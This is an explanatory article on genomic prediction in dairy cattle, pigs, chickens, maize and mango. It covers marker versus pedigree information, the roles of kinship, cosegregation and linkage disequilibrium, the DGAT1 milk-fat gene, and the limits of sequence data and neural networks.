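The selection adjustment cancels out of the gain, which is (44 − 15)/0.88, or 33 points, but it does affect the level. It averages about 2 points over all traits but accounts for 16 of the 53 points for net merit. The gains are therefore better supported than the levels, which depend on the assumption that selection lowers the measured reliability of both kinds of prediction by the same amount.

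On average, realised reliability was 50% with markers and 27% without, which corresponds to accuracies of 0.71 and 0.52. The gain was equivalent to adding records from 11 more daughters per bull. For daughter pregnancy rate, which has a heritability of only 4%, it was equivalent to adding records from 35 more.

The model's equations had given an expected reliability of 63%, the same as in VanRaden's simulation. The researchers suggested that the observed reliability was lower partly because causal variants lie between the markers, while the model places every effect at a marker.

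### More bulls or more markers

VanRaden and colleagues repeated the net merit prediction with smaller reference populations. With 1,151 bulls, genomic prediction had an R² 4 percentage points higher than parent average. The gain was 9 points with 2,130 bulls, 13 with 2,609 and 17 with the full 3,576. They also kept the full set of bulls and reduced the number of markers. R² for net merit was 25% with 9,604 markers, 26% with 19,208 and 28% with 38,416.

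Roughly doubling the number of bulls in the reference population therefore added about 5 points, while doubling the number of markers added 1 or 2. These gains aren't perfectly comparable, because the test bulls changed along with the reference population (the smallest version had only 251 test bulls), whereas the marker comparison used the same bulls throughout. The difference is still large. For the nine traits tested, a quarter of the markers gave about 80% of the full set's gain over parent average.

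Relatively few markers are enough to predict well because Holsteins are closely related. Many descend from a handful of popular bulls, such as Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation, which appear four to ten generations back in the pedigrees. Their descendants share stretches of DNA that are 10 to 25% of a chromosome long. A few hundred markers per chromosome are enough to follow these stretches, and 9,604 markers over thirty chromosomes is about 320 each. Adding bulls, by contrast, gives the model more records to estimate each stretch's effect.

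A follow-up with a larger reference population supported this. In *Increased Reliability of Genetic Evaluations for Dairy Cattle in the United States*, Wiggans, Cooper and colleagues moved the cutoff to August 2006, which gave a reference population of 7,173 Holstein bulls and cows. The average gain in reliability for Holsteins over six traits was 28.4 points, compared with 22.2 in the earlier test. Over the same traits, the average gain was 20.7 points for Jerseys, with a reference population of 1,819, and 12.8 for Brown Swiss, with 1,010. For pregnancy rate in Brown Swiss, genomic prediction did slightly worse than parent average.

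The follow-up also found that some predictions were exaggerated. Holstein bulls predicted to differ by 10 kg of protein differed by 8.7 kg on average. A breeder could still rank the bulls correctly with such predictions, but would expect too much from the best ones.

### The American evaluation in 2026

The non-profit Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) now runs the American evaluations. According to CDCB's *National Cooperator Database*, laboratories had genotyped 13 million animals by June 2026, of which 93% were female and 88% Holstein. The first million took seven years from 2008 and the tenth took seven months, according to CDCB's *10M Animal Genotypes in National Cooperator Database* (2024). Not all genotyped animals belong to the reference population, because calves have no records yet.

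The number of records also varies widely by trait. *CDCB Overview and System* (Carrillo, 2026) lists about 112 million lactations but only 11,922 records of residual feed intake, a measure of feed efficiency.

The number of markers has grown much less. USDA raised it to 43,385 in August 2009, and it later reached the 78,964 that Wiggans and Carrillo described. In August 2024 it fell to 69,200, less than twice the 2009 test's total. CDCB's *August 2024 Evaluations* (2024) explains that the discarded markers had small effects on every trait, were missing from recent chips or gave poorer readings. For nearly all traits, predictions from the old and new lists correlated at about 99.6%, and processing took 12% less time.

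Reliabilities have risen too. When official evaluations began, USDA's *Comparison of December 2008 genomic and traditional evaluations for young bulls* gave 7,326 young Holsteins an average reliability of 70% for milk, compared with 38% without markers. In April 2025, reliabilities were about 80% for yield and 78% for conformation among bulls ranked around thirtieth in Holstein Association USA's *Top 100 DWP$ Genomic Young Bulls* (2025), which is ordered by a profit index. These are elite bulls, so their reliabilities may differ from the average for all young bulls. The figures are also calculated, and only the daughters' later records can test them.

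Genomic predictions can be highly reliable across the breed but still rank the best bulls poorly. *How reliable are genomic evaluations*, in Hoard's Dairyman, compared genomic predictions from 2014 with later results and found that the realised reliability for net merit was only 6% among the top 10% of bulls and zero among the top 100. Changes to the net merit formula account for some of this, but a sharp drop is expected anyway, because the top bulls' predictions are close together while their errors are as large as those for other bulls. For example, a reliability of 50% across a normally distributed population falls to about 14% within the top tenth.

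### Evidence about causes

VanRaden and colleagues connected a few marker effects to known genes. The largest effects on fat percentage were next to *DGAT1*, a gene that other researchers had already shown to affect it. Markers on either side of another known gene, *ABCG2*, had large effects on protein percentage. A region of chromosome 18 had the largest effects on seven traits, including productive life, calving ease and stature.

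For most other traits, the effects were spread over all the chromosomes, and only a few effects were larger. Allowing for large effects raised R² by 8 points for fat percentage and 7 for protein percentage. It raised R² by no more than 2 points for any other trait and lowered it slightly for eight traits.

The researchers concluded that finding the known genes "demonstrates that genomic predictions work by tracking the inheritance of causal mutations". The test supports this for the large effects, because the model had no information about where *DGAT1* or *ABCG2* was and still assigned large effects to markers beside them.

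The X chromosome provided a second piece of evidence. A bull passes his X chromosome to all his daughters and none of his sons. If the effects that the model assigned to X markers belong to that chromosome, they should predict how much his merit as a father of sons differs from his merit as a father of daughters. The researchers checked this for net merit in 796 bulls with at least ten evaluated sons each. The theoretical slope was −1.0, and they found −1.3, with an uncertainty of 0.3. Effects that only reflected the overall quality of a bull's family should not predict this difference. However, the result locates an effect only to a chromosome, not to a gene, and the X chromosome accounted for only about 1% of the genetic variance in most traits.

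For everything else, the claim goes further than the evidence. Foot angle had a realised reliability of 37% with no gene identified, and the success of *DGAT1* is little evidence of how the model predicted foot angle. A marker inherited from Elevation may track a nearby variant that affects the trait, or it may only indicate membership of Elevation's family, whose merit may come from other chromosomes. Either would help predict the 1,759 young bulls, because they came from the same families as the reference population. The researchers warned that the predictions could be much less reliable in less-related animals.

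A bull passes his X chromosome to his daughters but not to his sons, so comparing sons with daughters allowed a sharper test of whether the effects assigned to that chromosome were in the right place. The comparison cannot test this for the other chromosomes, which he passes to both sexes alike.

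## Markers that predict from the wrong chromosome

In the Holstein test, nobody knew where most of the causal variants were, but in a simulation the researcher chooses their positions. Habier, Fernando and Garrick (2013), in *Genomic BLUP Decoded*, simulated dairy cattle with no marker on the same chromosome as a causal variant. GBLUP still predicted breeding values with an accuracy of about 0.22.

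That accuracy is low, but it would have been zero if GBLUP worked only by tracking the inheritance of causal mutations. The predictions worked because the markers showed which animals were related.

### Kinship across chromosomes

Suppose a chip reads half of a cow's chromosomes, and all the variants that affect milk yield are on the other half. A bull passes on one chromosome from each pair, independently of the other pairs, so knowing which copy of chromosome 1 a calf inherited from him doesn't help predict which copy of chromosome 2 it inherited. But the markers can still show that the calf has the same father as seven cows with milk records. Half-sisters share DNA on all their chromosomes, including those the chip doesn't read. If the seven cows give more milk than average, their father probably carries favourable variants, and the calf has probably inherited some of them.

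Henderson's BLUP makes the same kind of prediction from a pedigree. If heritability is 0.5 and the yields of the seven half-sisters average 200 kg above the population mean, BLUP predicts that the calf's breeding value is 100 kg above the mean. Habier and colleagues calculate the accuracy of such predictions as

accuracy = 0.5√(n/(n + (4 − h²)/h²))

where n is the number of half-siblings with records. For seven half-siblings and a heritability of 0.5, this is 0.35. Even an unlimited number would only raise it to 0.5, because half-siblings provide information about the father's breeding value and none about which half of his DNA the calf received. Every other calf of the same father gets the same prediction of 100 kg. Kinship can therefore help a breeder choose between families, but not between the members of one.

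Habier, Fernando and Dekkers (2007), in *The Impact of Genetic Relationship Information on Genome-Assisted Breeding Values*, showed that markers also capture the pedigree, which affects the accuracy of genomic prediction. Breeders had at first credited that accuracy entirely to linkage disequilibrium. Habier, Tetens and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, compare their results with the earlier simulations, in which 1,000 reference animals gave an accuracy of about 0.7 for the next generation. Linkage disequilibrium alone accounted for an estimated 0.55, and that part persisted fairly well over later generations.

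### Three sources and four designs

The 2007 analysis split accuracy into a part due to linkage disequilibrium and a remainder. The 2013 simulations divided the remainder into kinship and cosegregation, which is the joint inheritance of neighbouring stretches of DNA within a family. The researchers separated the three sources by treating one recent generation as the founders of the pedigree and measuring linkage disequilibrium only among them.

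If the letter G at a marker goes with a favourable variant among the founders, it predicts higher yield in every family. Cosegregation can make a marker predictive within a family even without that pattern. A bull might have G beside the favourable variant on one copy of a chromosome and A beside the unfavourable variant on the other. Daughters who inherit his G will tend to give more milk. Another bull might have the opposite pairing, so that G predicts lower yield among his daughters. GBLUP assigns G only one effect, but it can still use some of this family-specific information because several neighbouring markers together can form a combination that is distinctive of one bull's chromosome.

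Habier and colleagues built four versions of the simulation. In the first, they put the markers and the causal variants on separate chromosomes and simulated the two sets independently, so that kinship was the only source of information. In the second, they allowed cosegregation as well by putting both on the same chromosomes, but redrew the founders' alleles at the causal variants at random to remove any association with the markers. In the third, they isolated linkage disequilibrium by keeping that association and predicting animals that had no relatives in the reference population. The fourth included all three sources.

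The dairy version had 29 chromosomes, 20 causal variants per chromosome and a heritability of 0.5. The researchers created linkage disequilibrium by simulating a population of 1,500 animals that mated at random for 1,000 generations and then shrank to 100 animals for 15 more generations. They then formed families of 17 half-siblings, with seven from each family in the reference population and ten to be predicted. With 143 families, the reference population had 1,001 animals. The accuracies below are for 47,831 markers, averaged over 300 runs.

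| Sources available | Markers and causal variants on the same chromosomes | Linkage disequilibrium between them | Relatives in the reference population | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | No | No | Yes | 0.22 |
| Kinship and cosegregation | Yes | No | Yes | Little more than 0.22 |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Yes | Yes | No | 0.47 |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.56 |

The accuracies of the separate sources don't add up to the total. Kinship alone gave an accuracy of 0.22, and adding the other two sources raised it by 0.34, to 0.56. Linkage disequilibrium alone gave 0.47, so adding the other two raised it by only 0.09. The 0.22 is therefore the accuracy kinship could provide on its own, not its share of the 0.56.

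### Why more animals can weaken kinship information

A pedigree gave an accuracy of 0.35 for these animals, compared with 0.22 for GBLUP using kinship alone. The pedigree sets the relationship between animals from different families to exactly zero. GBLUP estimates relationships from markers, and two unrelated cows can have similar markers by chance. In the kinship-only design, this chance similarity doesn't help predict the causal variants, but GBLUP still gives the unrelated cow's record some weight.

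As the reference population grew from 98 to 1,995 animals, it still included seven half-siblings of each predicted animal, but the number of unrelated animals rose from 91 to 1,988. The small errors from the unrelated animals accumulated, and the accuracy from kinship alone declined. Linkage disequilibrium became more useful because more records improved the estimates of marker effects. With all three sources available, the advantage of having relatives in the reference population fell from 0.21 to 0.05.

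Adding markers didn't solve the problem, because neighbouring markers carry mostly the same information. Habier and colleagues estimated that the 47,831 markers measured kinship only as well as about 2,000 independent markers with equally common alleles would. When they omitted the 15 generations at a population size of 100, neighbouring markers were less correlated. The equivalent number of independent markers rose to about 6,000 and the accuracy from kinship alone rose to 0.30, while the accuracy from linkage disequilibrium alone fell.

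The researchers speculated that fitting pedigree relationships alongside the markers might prevent the decline in kinship information, but they didn't test this. The decline didn't occur in their maize simulations, where each plant had more close relatives in the reference population and kinship gave the same accuracy after the population quadrupled.

### The same accuracy in maize

The maize simulations followed a common breeding scheme. A breeder crosses two inbred lines and produces 60 doubled haploids, which are plants with two identical copies of every chromosome. The breeder then crosses each doubled haploid with the same inbred line, called the tester, to produce hybrids. Half of the hybrids from each family went into the reference population, so every predicted hybrid had 30 close relatives there. With 15 families, the reference population had 450 hybrids.

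In maize, kinship alone gave an accuracy of 0.56 across families, the same as all three sources together gave in dairy cattle. But the dairy predictor could distinguish between half-siblings, while the maize predictor could only identify the better families. Kinship explains none of the differences in predicted value within a family, so the maize predictor could not have helped a breeder choose the best plant from the best family.

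Cosegregation raised the maize accuracy to about 0.65 across families, and linkage disequilibrium added only a little more. Within families, cosegregation was more informative than linkage disequilibrium. Cosegregation mattered more in maize than in dairy cattle because the maize families were much larger and consisted of full siblings. The maize data also had fewer families, so the model had fewer distinct pairings of markers and causal variants to account for.

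The relative contributions of the three sources changed with 60 families and 1,800 reference hybrids. Within families, accuracy rose by 0.19 with linkage disequilibrium alone and fell by 0.07 with only kinship and cosegregation together. With all three sources, accuracy rose by 0.11.

### One generation later

Habier and colleagues next tested how long the information lasts. They crossed siblings of the original doubled haploids with founder lines, produced new families from those crosses, and predicted the new hybrids without refitting the model. They used the smaller reference population of 450 hybrids and measured accuracy within families.

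Accuracy was the same as in the previous generation with linkage disequilibrium alone, fell by 0.17 with kinship and cosegregation but no linkage disequilibrium, and fell by 0.11 with all three. Kinship contributes nothing within families, so these losses came from cosegregation. The researchers attributed them to chromosome swaps that broke up the stretches of DNA around the causal variants. They found the size of the drop surprising and suggested that the model had relied on fairly long stretches, which a single round of swaps is likely to break.

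A breeder who tested the predictions only on the current generation could not have foreseen this. Accuracy from linkage disequilibrium would have looked the same as equal accuracy from cosegregation until the next generation of plants had records. Testing more plants of the same generation would have measured the accuracy more precisely, but it would not have shown which source the accuracy came from. Telling the sources apart required a comparison in which one was missing or had weakened over enough generations.

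The test covered only one new generation, and its reference population contained only one generation of offspring. Habier and colleagues note that cosegregation might last longer if the reference families spanned several generations.

### How realistic the designs are

Habier and colleagues concede that two of their designs "seem contrived". One uses markers only from chromosomes without causal variants, and the other randomly redraws the founders' alleles, neither of which happens in real breeding.

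They reply that the kinship-only design isolates something that also happens with an ordinary chip. A marker acts as an indicator of kinship whenever it helps to explain the effect of a variant on another chromosome and neither linkage disequilibrium nor cosegregation accounts for this. This is a good reason to think that markers predict this way in real herds, but it gives little indication of how much they do. The model may need distant markers much less when others are close to the causal variants.

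They found that predictions for dairy half-siblings had a correlation of 0.81 when there were 98 reference animals and 0.37 when there were 1,995. These values were nearly the same in all three designs that included relatives, whether or not linkage disequilibrium was present. With linkage disequilibrium alone, the correlation was 0.29 throughout. Markers near the causal variants therefore improved the predictions, but kinship still influenced which animals received similar ones. As a result, breeders who select the animals with the highest predictions will tend to choose many from the same families, which increases inbreeding.

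The reply is weaker for the redrawn founders. Habier and colleagues point out that linkage disequilibrium varies along the genome, so some real causal variants may be only weakly associated with any marker. The design is therefore a reasonable model of part of a genome, but not all of it.

I think the artificial setup is a justified way to show that kinship alone can support a prediction, because the researchers could rule out the other sources only by removing every useful physical connection between markers and causal variants. A control task, which trains a linear probe on arbitrary labels, has a similar purpose. The specific accuracies generalize less well because they depend on the number of relatives, the history of the simulated population and the generation the researchers chose as founders. With a deeper pedigree, cosegregation would include information from more distant relatives,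 and Habier and colleagues expect it to generally become more important.

In *The importance of information on relatives*, Clark, Hickey and colleagues (2012) made a less artificial comparison by varying how closely the predicted animals were related to the reference population. They compared GBLUP with BLUP based on one generation of pedigree and on ten. In their simulations, GBLUP had an accuracy of 0.57 for animals with close relatives in the reference population, 0.41 for those with distant relatives and 0.34 for unrelated animals. BLUP with ten generations of pedigree had accuracies of 0.42, 0.21 and 0.03, so it lost most of its accuracy when the animals were unrelated, whereas GBLUP kept more than half.

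### Removing the relatives of real bulls

The German Holstein study made a similar comparison with 3,863 real bulls, all of which had records from at least 30 daughters. Habier and colleagues assembled reference populations of about 2,096 bulls that differed in how closely their bulls could be related to the bulls being predicted. The first kind could include fathers, full brothers and half-brothers. The second could include half-brothers but no closer relatives, and the third and fourth excluded half-brothers too. They kept the size constant so that any loss of accuracy wouldn't be due to fewer records.

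Accuracy fell for all four traits as the researchers removed half-brothers and then more distant relatives. To estimate how much would remain without kinship, they compared the accuracy of the genomic predictions with that of pedigree predictions in the same four situations:

genomic accuracy = accuracy from linkage disequilibrium + d × relative pedigree accuracy

The relative pedigree accuracy is 1 when the closest relatives are present, and d is the genomic accuracy that would be lost if the relative pedigree accuracy fell to zero. Fitting a straight line gives an estimate of the genomic accuracy at zero. For milk yield, the best accuracy with close relatives was 0.68, and the estimated accuracy from linkage disequilibrium was 0.41 with BayesB and 0.21 with GBLUP. These estimates are rough because each line has only four points and extends beyond the data. The approach also has no separate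 term for cosegregation.

Still, it showed differences that the overall accuracies had hidden. BayesB and GBLUP predicted protein yield about equally well when relatives were available, but their estimated accuracies from linkage disequilibrium were 0.29 and 0.17. Halving the reference population while keeping the close relatives reduced the overall accuracy for the yield traits by only 0.03 to 0.05, but for milk yield with BayesB it reduced the part attributed to linkage disequilibrium from 0.41 to 0.24. A breeder who saw only the overall accuracy might have concluded that the smaller population was nearly as good.

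Data from Denmark, Sweden and Finland also suggest that markers capture some family resemblance. *Partitioning additive genetic variance into genomic and remaining polygenic components* reports that about 44,000 markers explained more than 92% of the additive genetic variance in dairy traits. When the model also included pedigree effects, the markers' share fell to between 71% and 85%. This shows that markers and pedigree can account for the same variation. Because of that overlap, the split doesn't measure kinship in the sense of the 2013 simulations.

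Genomic selection can leave candidates without the relatives' records on which its accuracy depends. In an example from Habier and colleagues, breeders use genomic predictions to select a progeny-tested bull's sons at about one and a half years of age. The grandsons become candidates about two and a half years later, but progeny testing takes about four years, so their fathers and paternal uncles have no daughters' records yet. The grandsons' predictions would therefore be less accurate than their fathers' were, even if the marker effects had not changed.

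### Five generations of laying hens

Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, followed this decline in a commercial line of brown-egg chickens. They fitted predictors for 16 traits, including egg weight, shell colour and body weight, using two generations that included 777 genotyped birds. They then tested the predictors, without refitting, on five later generations.

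Relationships halve at each generation, so accuracy that comes from kinship alone should fall to about 0.71 (√0.5) of its previous value each time. The pedigree predictions fell at about this rate, and for some traits they had practically no accuracy after three generations. The average accuracy of the genomic predictions fell from 0.43 to 0.33 in the first step, close to the 0.30 expected from kinship alone. If kinship had been the only source of accuracy, the average would have fallen to about 0.11 by the fifth generation.

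The genomic predictions retained more than that, though the amount varied by trait. Wolc and colleagues used BayesCπ to estimate how many causal variants each trait had. In the fifth generation, a version of GBLUP that analysed early and late records together had an average accuracy of 0.43 for the four traits with apparently the fewest causal variants and 0.24 for the four with apparently the most. The researchers treated these as good estimates of the accuracy due to linkage disequilibrium, because five generations had greatly diluted the original kinship. But each generation had only about 300 birds for testing, so the results for individual traits were noisy. Breeders were also selecting on these traits throughout, which can change the associations between markers and causal variants.

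Refitting the model with another generation of records raised the average accuracy in the following generation from 0.33 to 0.49. The new records supplied closer relatives, but they also made the reference population larger, so the improvement can't be credited to kinship alone. Wolc and colleagues recommended refitting every generation.

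## Whether knowing the causal genes improves the prediction

A predictor that used the causal variants directly would not lose accuracy when recombination separates them from their markers, and it might also be more accurate from the start. *DGAT1* is a good test case because geneticists have studied its effect on milk more thoroughly than that of almost any other cattle gene. It lies beside the markers with the largest effects on fat percentage in the Holstein test.

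### How geneticists traced milk fat to one gene

*DGAT1* encodes an enzyme that performs the last step in making triglycerides, which account for about 98% of the fat in milk. Mice without a working copy of the gene cannot produce milk.

The search began with bulls that had two different versions of a stretch of chromosome 14. Sons who inherited one version had daughters with fattier milk than sons who inherited the other. Geneticists compared the markers around this stretch in many families and narrowed the location of the cause to a segment so short that chromosomes swap pieces within it in only about 3% of eggs or sperm. The matching segment of the human genome contained *DGAT1*, so they sequenced the gene in bulls with both versions and in some of their offspring.

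They found four differences and ruled out one, because a fat-raising copy and the fat-lowering copy had the same letter there. Two others were in parts of the gene that do not code for protein. The fourth, called K232A, changes the amino acid at position 232 of the enzyme from lysine (K) to alanine (A). The K version raises milk fat.

Grisart, Farnir and colleagues, who had found K232A in this way, then tested whether it was the cause. On a denser map of the segment, the association with fat percentage was strongest at *DGAT1*. Another variant that cattle usually inherit along with K232A could still have been responsible, so they put each version of the gene into cultured insect cells and measured how fast the enzyme made triglycerides. The K version had a higher maximum rate.

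In the Dutch bulls the geneticists studied, K232A accounted for 64% of the genetic variance in fat percentage. Each K copy in a bull raised his daughters' average fat yield by about 5 kg, but lowered their milk yield by 158 kg and their protein yield by about 3 kg. *Recessive Effect of GC-NPFFR2 rs137147462 on Somatic Cell Score* reports a similar pattern in Japanese Holsteins, where cows with two K copies gave less milk with higher percentages of fat and protein. Only 13 cows in that study had two K copies.

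For more than a decade, most researchers assumed that the faster enzyme was the whole explanation. Fink, Lopdell and colleagues (2020), in *A new mechanism for a familiar mutation*, re-examined this using measurements of gene activity in the udders of 375 cows. Cows with the K version had more *DGAT1* RNA, the working copy of the gene from which a cell builds the enzyme. But two variants outside the gene were more strongly associated with the amount of RNA, and they were so closely correlated with K232A that records from cows could not separate the effects of the three.

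The researchers therefore built two copies of the gene that differed only at K232A and put them into cultured cow udder cells. Before using RNA, cells splice it, which means cutting out the stretches that do not code for protein. The cells spliced the K version more efficiently at two of the four places tested, the same two where splicing had differed between cows. At one of these, they produced about twice as much finished RNA from the K version. So K232A may raise milk fat through a faster enzyme, more enzyme or both, and Fink and colleagues could not say how much each contributes.

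The evidence that K232A affects milk fat held up, but the explanation of how it does so changed. Breeders had no reason to revise any breeding values, because their models use the size of the effect, not its mechanism.

### What allowing for a large effect added

In the Holstein test, allowing for large effects raised R² from 55% to 63% for fat percentage and from 51% to 58% for protein percentage. For most traits, however, VanRaden and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear models' predictions correlated above 0.99, so a breeder would have chosen nearly the same bulls with either.

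Fat percentage should be close to the best case for a model that allows large effects, because a single gene, *DGAT1*, has so much influence on it. But the linear model, which did not allow for a major gene, provided 30 of the 38 percentage points gained over parent average. It could spread the effect of *DGAT1* over many nearby markers, and this worked well because the young bulls had inherited those markers and the gene together.

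The nonlinear model had no information about the location of *DGAT1* either. Its 8 extra points came from allowing for large effects, and a breeder who put K232A itself into the model might gain somewhat more. For traits without such a gene, there was little to gain. In VanRaden's earlier simulation, with 100 causal variants, the nonlinear model's advantage averaged 3 points. The smaller advantage in real bulls led the researchers to conclude that most traits have more than 100 causal variants.

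### Adding known regions to the model

Researchers can also tell a model where causal variants are likely to be. Sarup, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Increased prediction accuracy using a genomic feature model*, tried this with 3,085 Danish Duroc boars. They looked up regions of the genome that earlier studies had linked to various pig traits, then split the genetic value in GBLUP into two parts:

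y = μ + g_f + g_r + e

Here g_f is the contribution of markers in the chosen regions and g_r that of all other markers. Each part has its own similarity matrix and variance, so the model can give the chosen regions more weight if the records support it.

For lean meat percentage, the correlation between predictions and records was 5.6% higher than with ordinary GBLUP. Predictions of feed efficiency and daily weight gain did not improve. The 5.6% comes from the best of several significance cut-offs the researchers tried for choosing regions, so it may be slightly too high.

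They considered the most significant groups of regions biologically meaningful, since many involved muscle, fat, immunity or body shape. I find this only partly convincing, because the three groups most strongly associated with lean meat were regions for white blood cell count, the circumference of a leg bone and head mass. The regions for the thickness of the main back muscle came eleventh.

Sarup and colleagues also simulated traits with a heritability of 0.2, using the boars' real genotypes. Because the records were noisy, even a perfect prediction of genetic value would have a correlation of only 0.45 with them. Ordinary GBLUP reached a correlation of 0.22, and the model with known regions reached up to 0.30. The model with known regions beat GBLUP only if the causal variants in the chosen regions explained more than 10% of the genetic variance and those regions contained few markers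 without effects. The second condition often isn't met in real databases, because a region linked to a trait usually includes many variants that don't affect it.

*MultiBLUP* (2014) applied a similar method to humans and mice. The human data covered seven diseases, with about 5,000 people for each. *MultiBLUP* gave a separate term to the major histocompatibility complex, a region of chromosome 6 with many immune genes. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual disease status from 0.21 to 0.35 for rheumatoid arthritis and from 0.25 to 0.56 for type 1 diabetes.

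They also tested functional annotation, which labels DNA by what it does. Giving a separate term to markers associated with gene activity improved predictions for the same two diseases. For Crohn's disease, adding separate terms for two genes and two biological pathways that other studies had implicated raised the correlation only from 0.316 to 0.319.

The 1,940 mice descended from eight founder lines and were therefore closely related. Over 139 traits, the average correlation was 0.335 for BLUP and 0.336 for a version of MultiBLUP that searched for important regions automatically. The mouse traits may have had fewer large effects than the human diseases, but a simulation suggests that relatedness also reduced MultiBLUP's advantage. The simulation used real genotypes from both species, divided the genome into five regions and placed all the causal variants in one. MultiBLUP had a large advantage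 over BLUP in humans and a much smaller one in mice, where BLUP already predicted well.

### Sequencing the whole genome

Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of an animal's DNA, so the data should include most of the causal variants. In simulations, this can greatly improve prediction. Ben Zaabza and colleagues review a study with simulated sequence data and three causal variants on a single chromosome, in which BayesB reached an accuracy of 0.97 and GBLUP only 0.50.

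The gains in real livestock have been much smaller. Researchers have usually sequenced a limited number of animals and used them to infer the missing letters in animals with only chip data, which is called imputation. They then selected the variants that seemed most important and added them to the chip markers or used them instead. The review gives these results:

| Animals and method | Sequence variants used | Change in accuracy |
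|---|---|---|
| Nordic Red cattle | Markers for the 15 strongest regions, added to a chip | About 3% |
| Nordic Holsteins | Same | About 4% |
| French Holsteins | Same | About 5% |
| About 27,000 Holstein bulls, BayesA | 16,648 variants with the largest estimated effects, added to a chip | About 3% |
| About 27,000 Holstein bulls, single-step GBLUP | Selected variants | None |
| Pigs, BayesR | 40,000 selected variants instead of a 40,000-marker chip | 0.55 to 0.59 |
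| Pigs, single-step GBLUP | Same | 0.59 to 0.60 |

BayesR, a method related to BayesB, sorts markers into several classes by effect size. Single-step GBLUP combines genomic similarity with pedigree, so it can also use the records of ungenotyped animals. In the pigs, single-step GBLUP with the ordinary chip was as accurate as BayesR with the selected sequence variants. The extra records from relatives therefore improved accuracy about as much as the better choice of variants did.

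Sequence data may help more if the causal variants are rare, because chips mostly contain common markers, which are poor substitutes for rare variants. In a simulation based on a Belgian Blue cattle pedigree, sequence data improved accuracy by up to 30% when the causal variants had frequencies below 1%, but by less than 2% when they were as common as other variants.

### Selecting markers on the test animals

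Selecting variants by their association with a trait can make a prediction look much more accurate than it is. This happens when researchers run the association tests on all the animals and only afterwards set some aside for testing the prediction.

Suppose a breeder has 1,000 animals, 50,000 independent markers and a trait that is pure noise. The 100 markers with the strongest associations will each have a correlation of about 0.11 with the trait by chance. The 1,000 animals include 200 that the breeder will later use for testing, so a score that adds up the 100 markers, each with the sign of its association, would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the trait in those 200. In new animals the correlation would be zero. Real markers are correlated with their neighbours, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but choosing the markers without using the test animals' records prevents it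 in either case.

Munyengwa, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Increased genomic predictive ability in mango using GWAS-preselected variants and fixed-effect SNPs*, took this precaution. They had 225 mango trees with about 10 million variants each. They tested predictions on 41 trees that serve as parents in an Australian breeding programme, and ran the association tests only on the others. For fruit weight, the correlation between predictions and records was 0.65 with about 20,000 markers, 0.67 with all 10 million variants, and 0.78 with 20,000 variants selected by association.

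Much of this predictive ability came from ancestry. The collection includes trees of Indian and Southeast Asian origin, and a model can predict fruit weight partly from a tree's group. The researchers corrected for this by separately fitting the six main patterns of genetic difference between the trees. The correlation using all variants then fell to 0.30, and using selected variants raised it to 0.58.

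That gain is probably an overestimate. The researchers tried four association methods with seven numbers of variants each, and 0.58 is the best of the 28 results. With only 41 test trees, each correlation has a standard error between 0.10 and 0.15, so the best result is probably partly luck. In a second test, which rotated all the trees through the test group, selecting variants still improved predictions with the ancestry correction, from 0.32 to 0.48. Without the correction, selecting variants did not improve predictions for any trait in this test.

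The result for fruit colour was more like the one for *DGAT1*. One marker on chromosome 15 was strongly associated with red blush and was about 500 DNA letters from a gene resembling one that affects fruit colour. Fitting the strongly associated markers separately from the rest raised the ancestry-corrected correlation from 0.44 to 0.62. Doing the same for fruit weight made no difference.

In the pig study, Sarup and colleagues also selected markers by their association with the trait in the training animals, without outside information. These markers appeared to explain far more of the genetic variance than GBLUP did in the same animals, but they did not improve predictions for the test animals, so the better fit to the training records was not evidence that the markers were closer to the causes.

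### Why there is little to add among relatives

A new variant improves a prediction only if it contributes something that the existing markers miss. If it accounts for a share q of the genetic variance, and the markers already capture a share c of its contribution, then adding it with its exact effect raises reliability by about

q(1 − c)

For example, if a variant explains 1% of the genetic variance and the markers already capture 80% of that share, including the variant would add 0.2 percentage points. A hundred such variants would add 20 points, but geneticists would have to find all of them and estimate their effects accurately. Most farm-animal traits depend on thousands of variants, so q is usually well below 1%.

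Among close relatives, c is high because the markers can track the long stretches of DNA that the animals share. Ben Zaabza and colleagues put these stretches at 1 to 5 million letters long in cattle. A chip with 50,000 markers has roughly one every 55,000 letters, so each stretch contains about 20 to 90 markers.

The review gives a formula for the share of genetic variance that markers can capture, m/(m + M), where m is the number of markers and M is the number of independent segments. With 50,000 markers and 3,000 segments, the share is 94%, so even a complete list of causal variants could add only the remaining 6%. With 15,000 segments, the review's higher estimate for Holsteins, the share falls to 77%. The formula assumes that causal variants are as closely associated with markers as markers are with each other, so it probably overstates the share for rare variants.

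Another formula in the review shows how much this depends on the population. The expected squared correlation between two positions is

r² = 1/(2 + 4N_e c)

where N_e is the effective population size and c is now the genetic distance between the positions. For neighbouring markers on a 50,000-marker cattle chip, this gives about 0.45 for an effective size of 100 and 0.04 for 10,000. This is why GBLUP needs only about 10,000 markers in some cattle breeds but about 300,000 in humans, and why finding causal variants may matter more when breeders predict merit in distant populations.

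Even with the complete sequence, a breeder has to estimate the size of each variant's effect from records, which is why adding bulls helped more than adding markers in the Holstein test.

Long shared stretches also make causal variants harder to find. In the review's simulation of 2,000 causal variants, researchers could detect many of them with an effective population size of 200 if each animal had a very large number of progeny records. With an effective size of 20, they detected very few, even though the animals' breeding values were almost perfectly accurate.

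### Linear models and neural networks

A sum of marker effects also leaves out interactions, in which the effect of one variant depends on another variant or on the environment. A neural network could in principle learn them. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared neural networks with linear regression for human polygenic scores, which estimate a person's genetic tendency towards a trait or disease, much as genomic breeding values do. The comparison used simulated traits and 28 real ones from the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health data.

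Linear regression predicted better than the neural networks, both from genetic data alone and from genetic and environmental data together. The researchers found evidence of small nonlinear effects, but linkage disequilibrium can produce some apparent interactions. Suppose a causal variant occurs only on chromosomes with G at one marker and T at the next, so that it takes both letters to identify the variant. A network would learn to use the two markers in combination, which looks like an interaction between genes even though there is only one variant and its effect is additive.

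Part of what a network learns may therefore be how to detect the causal variant better from its neighbours. Kelemen and colleagues concluded that this joint tagging confounds neural-network scores and may currently limit their usefulness. The result applies to the networks and traits they tested, and larger datasets could change it. But it gives breeders little reason to expect a more flexible model to predict better because it is closer to the biology.

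### When breeders need the causal variant

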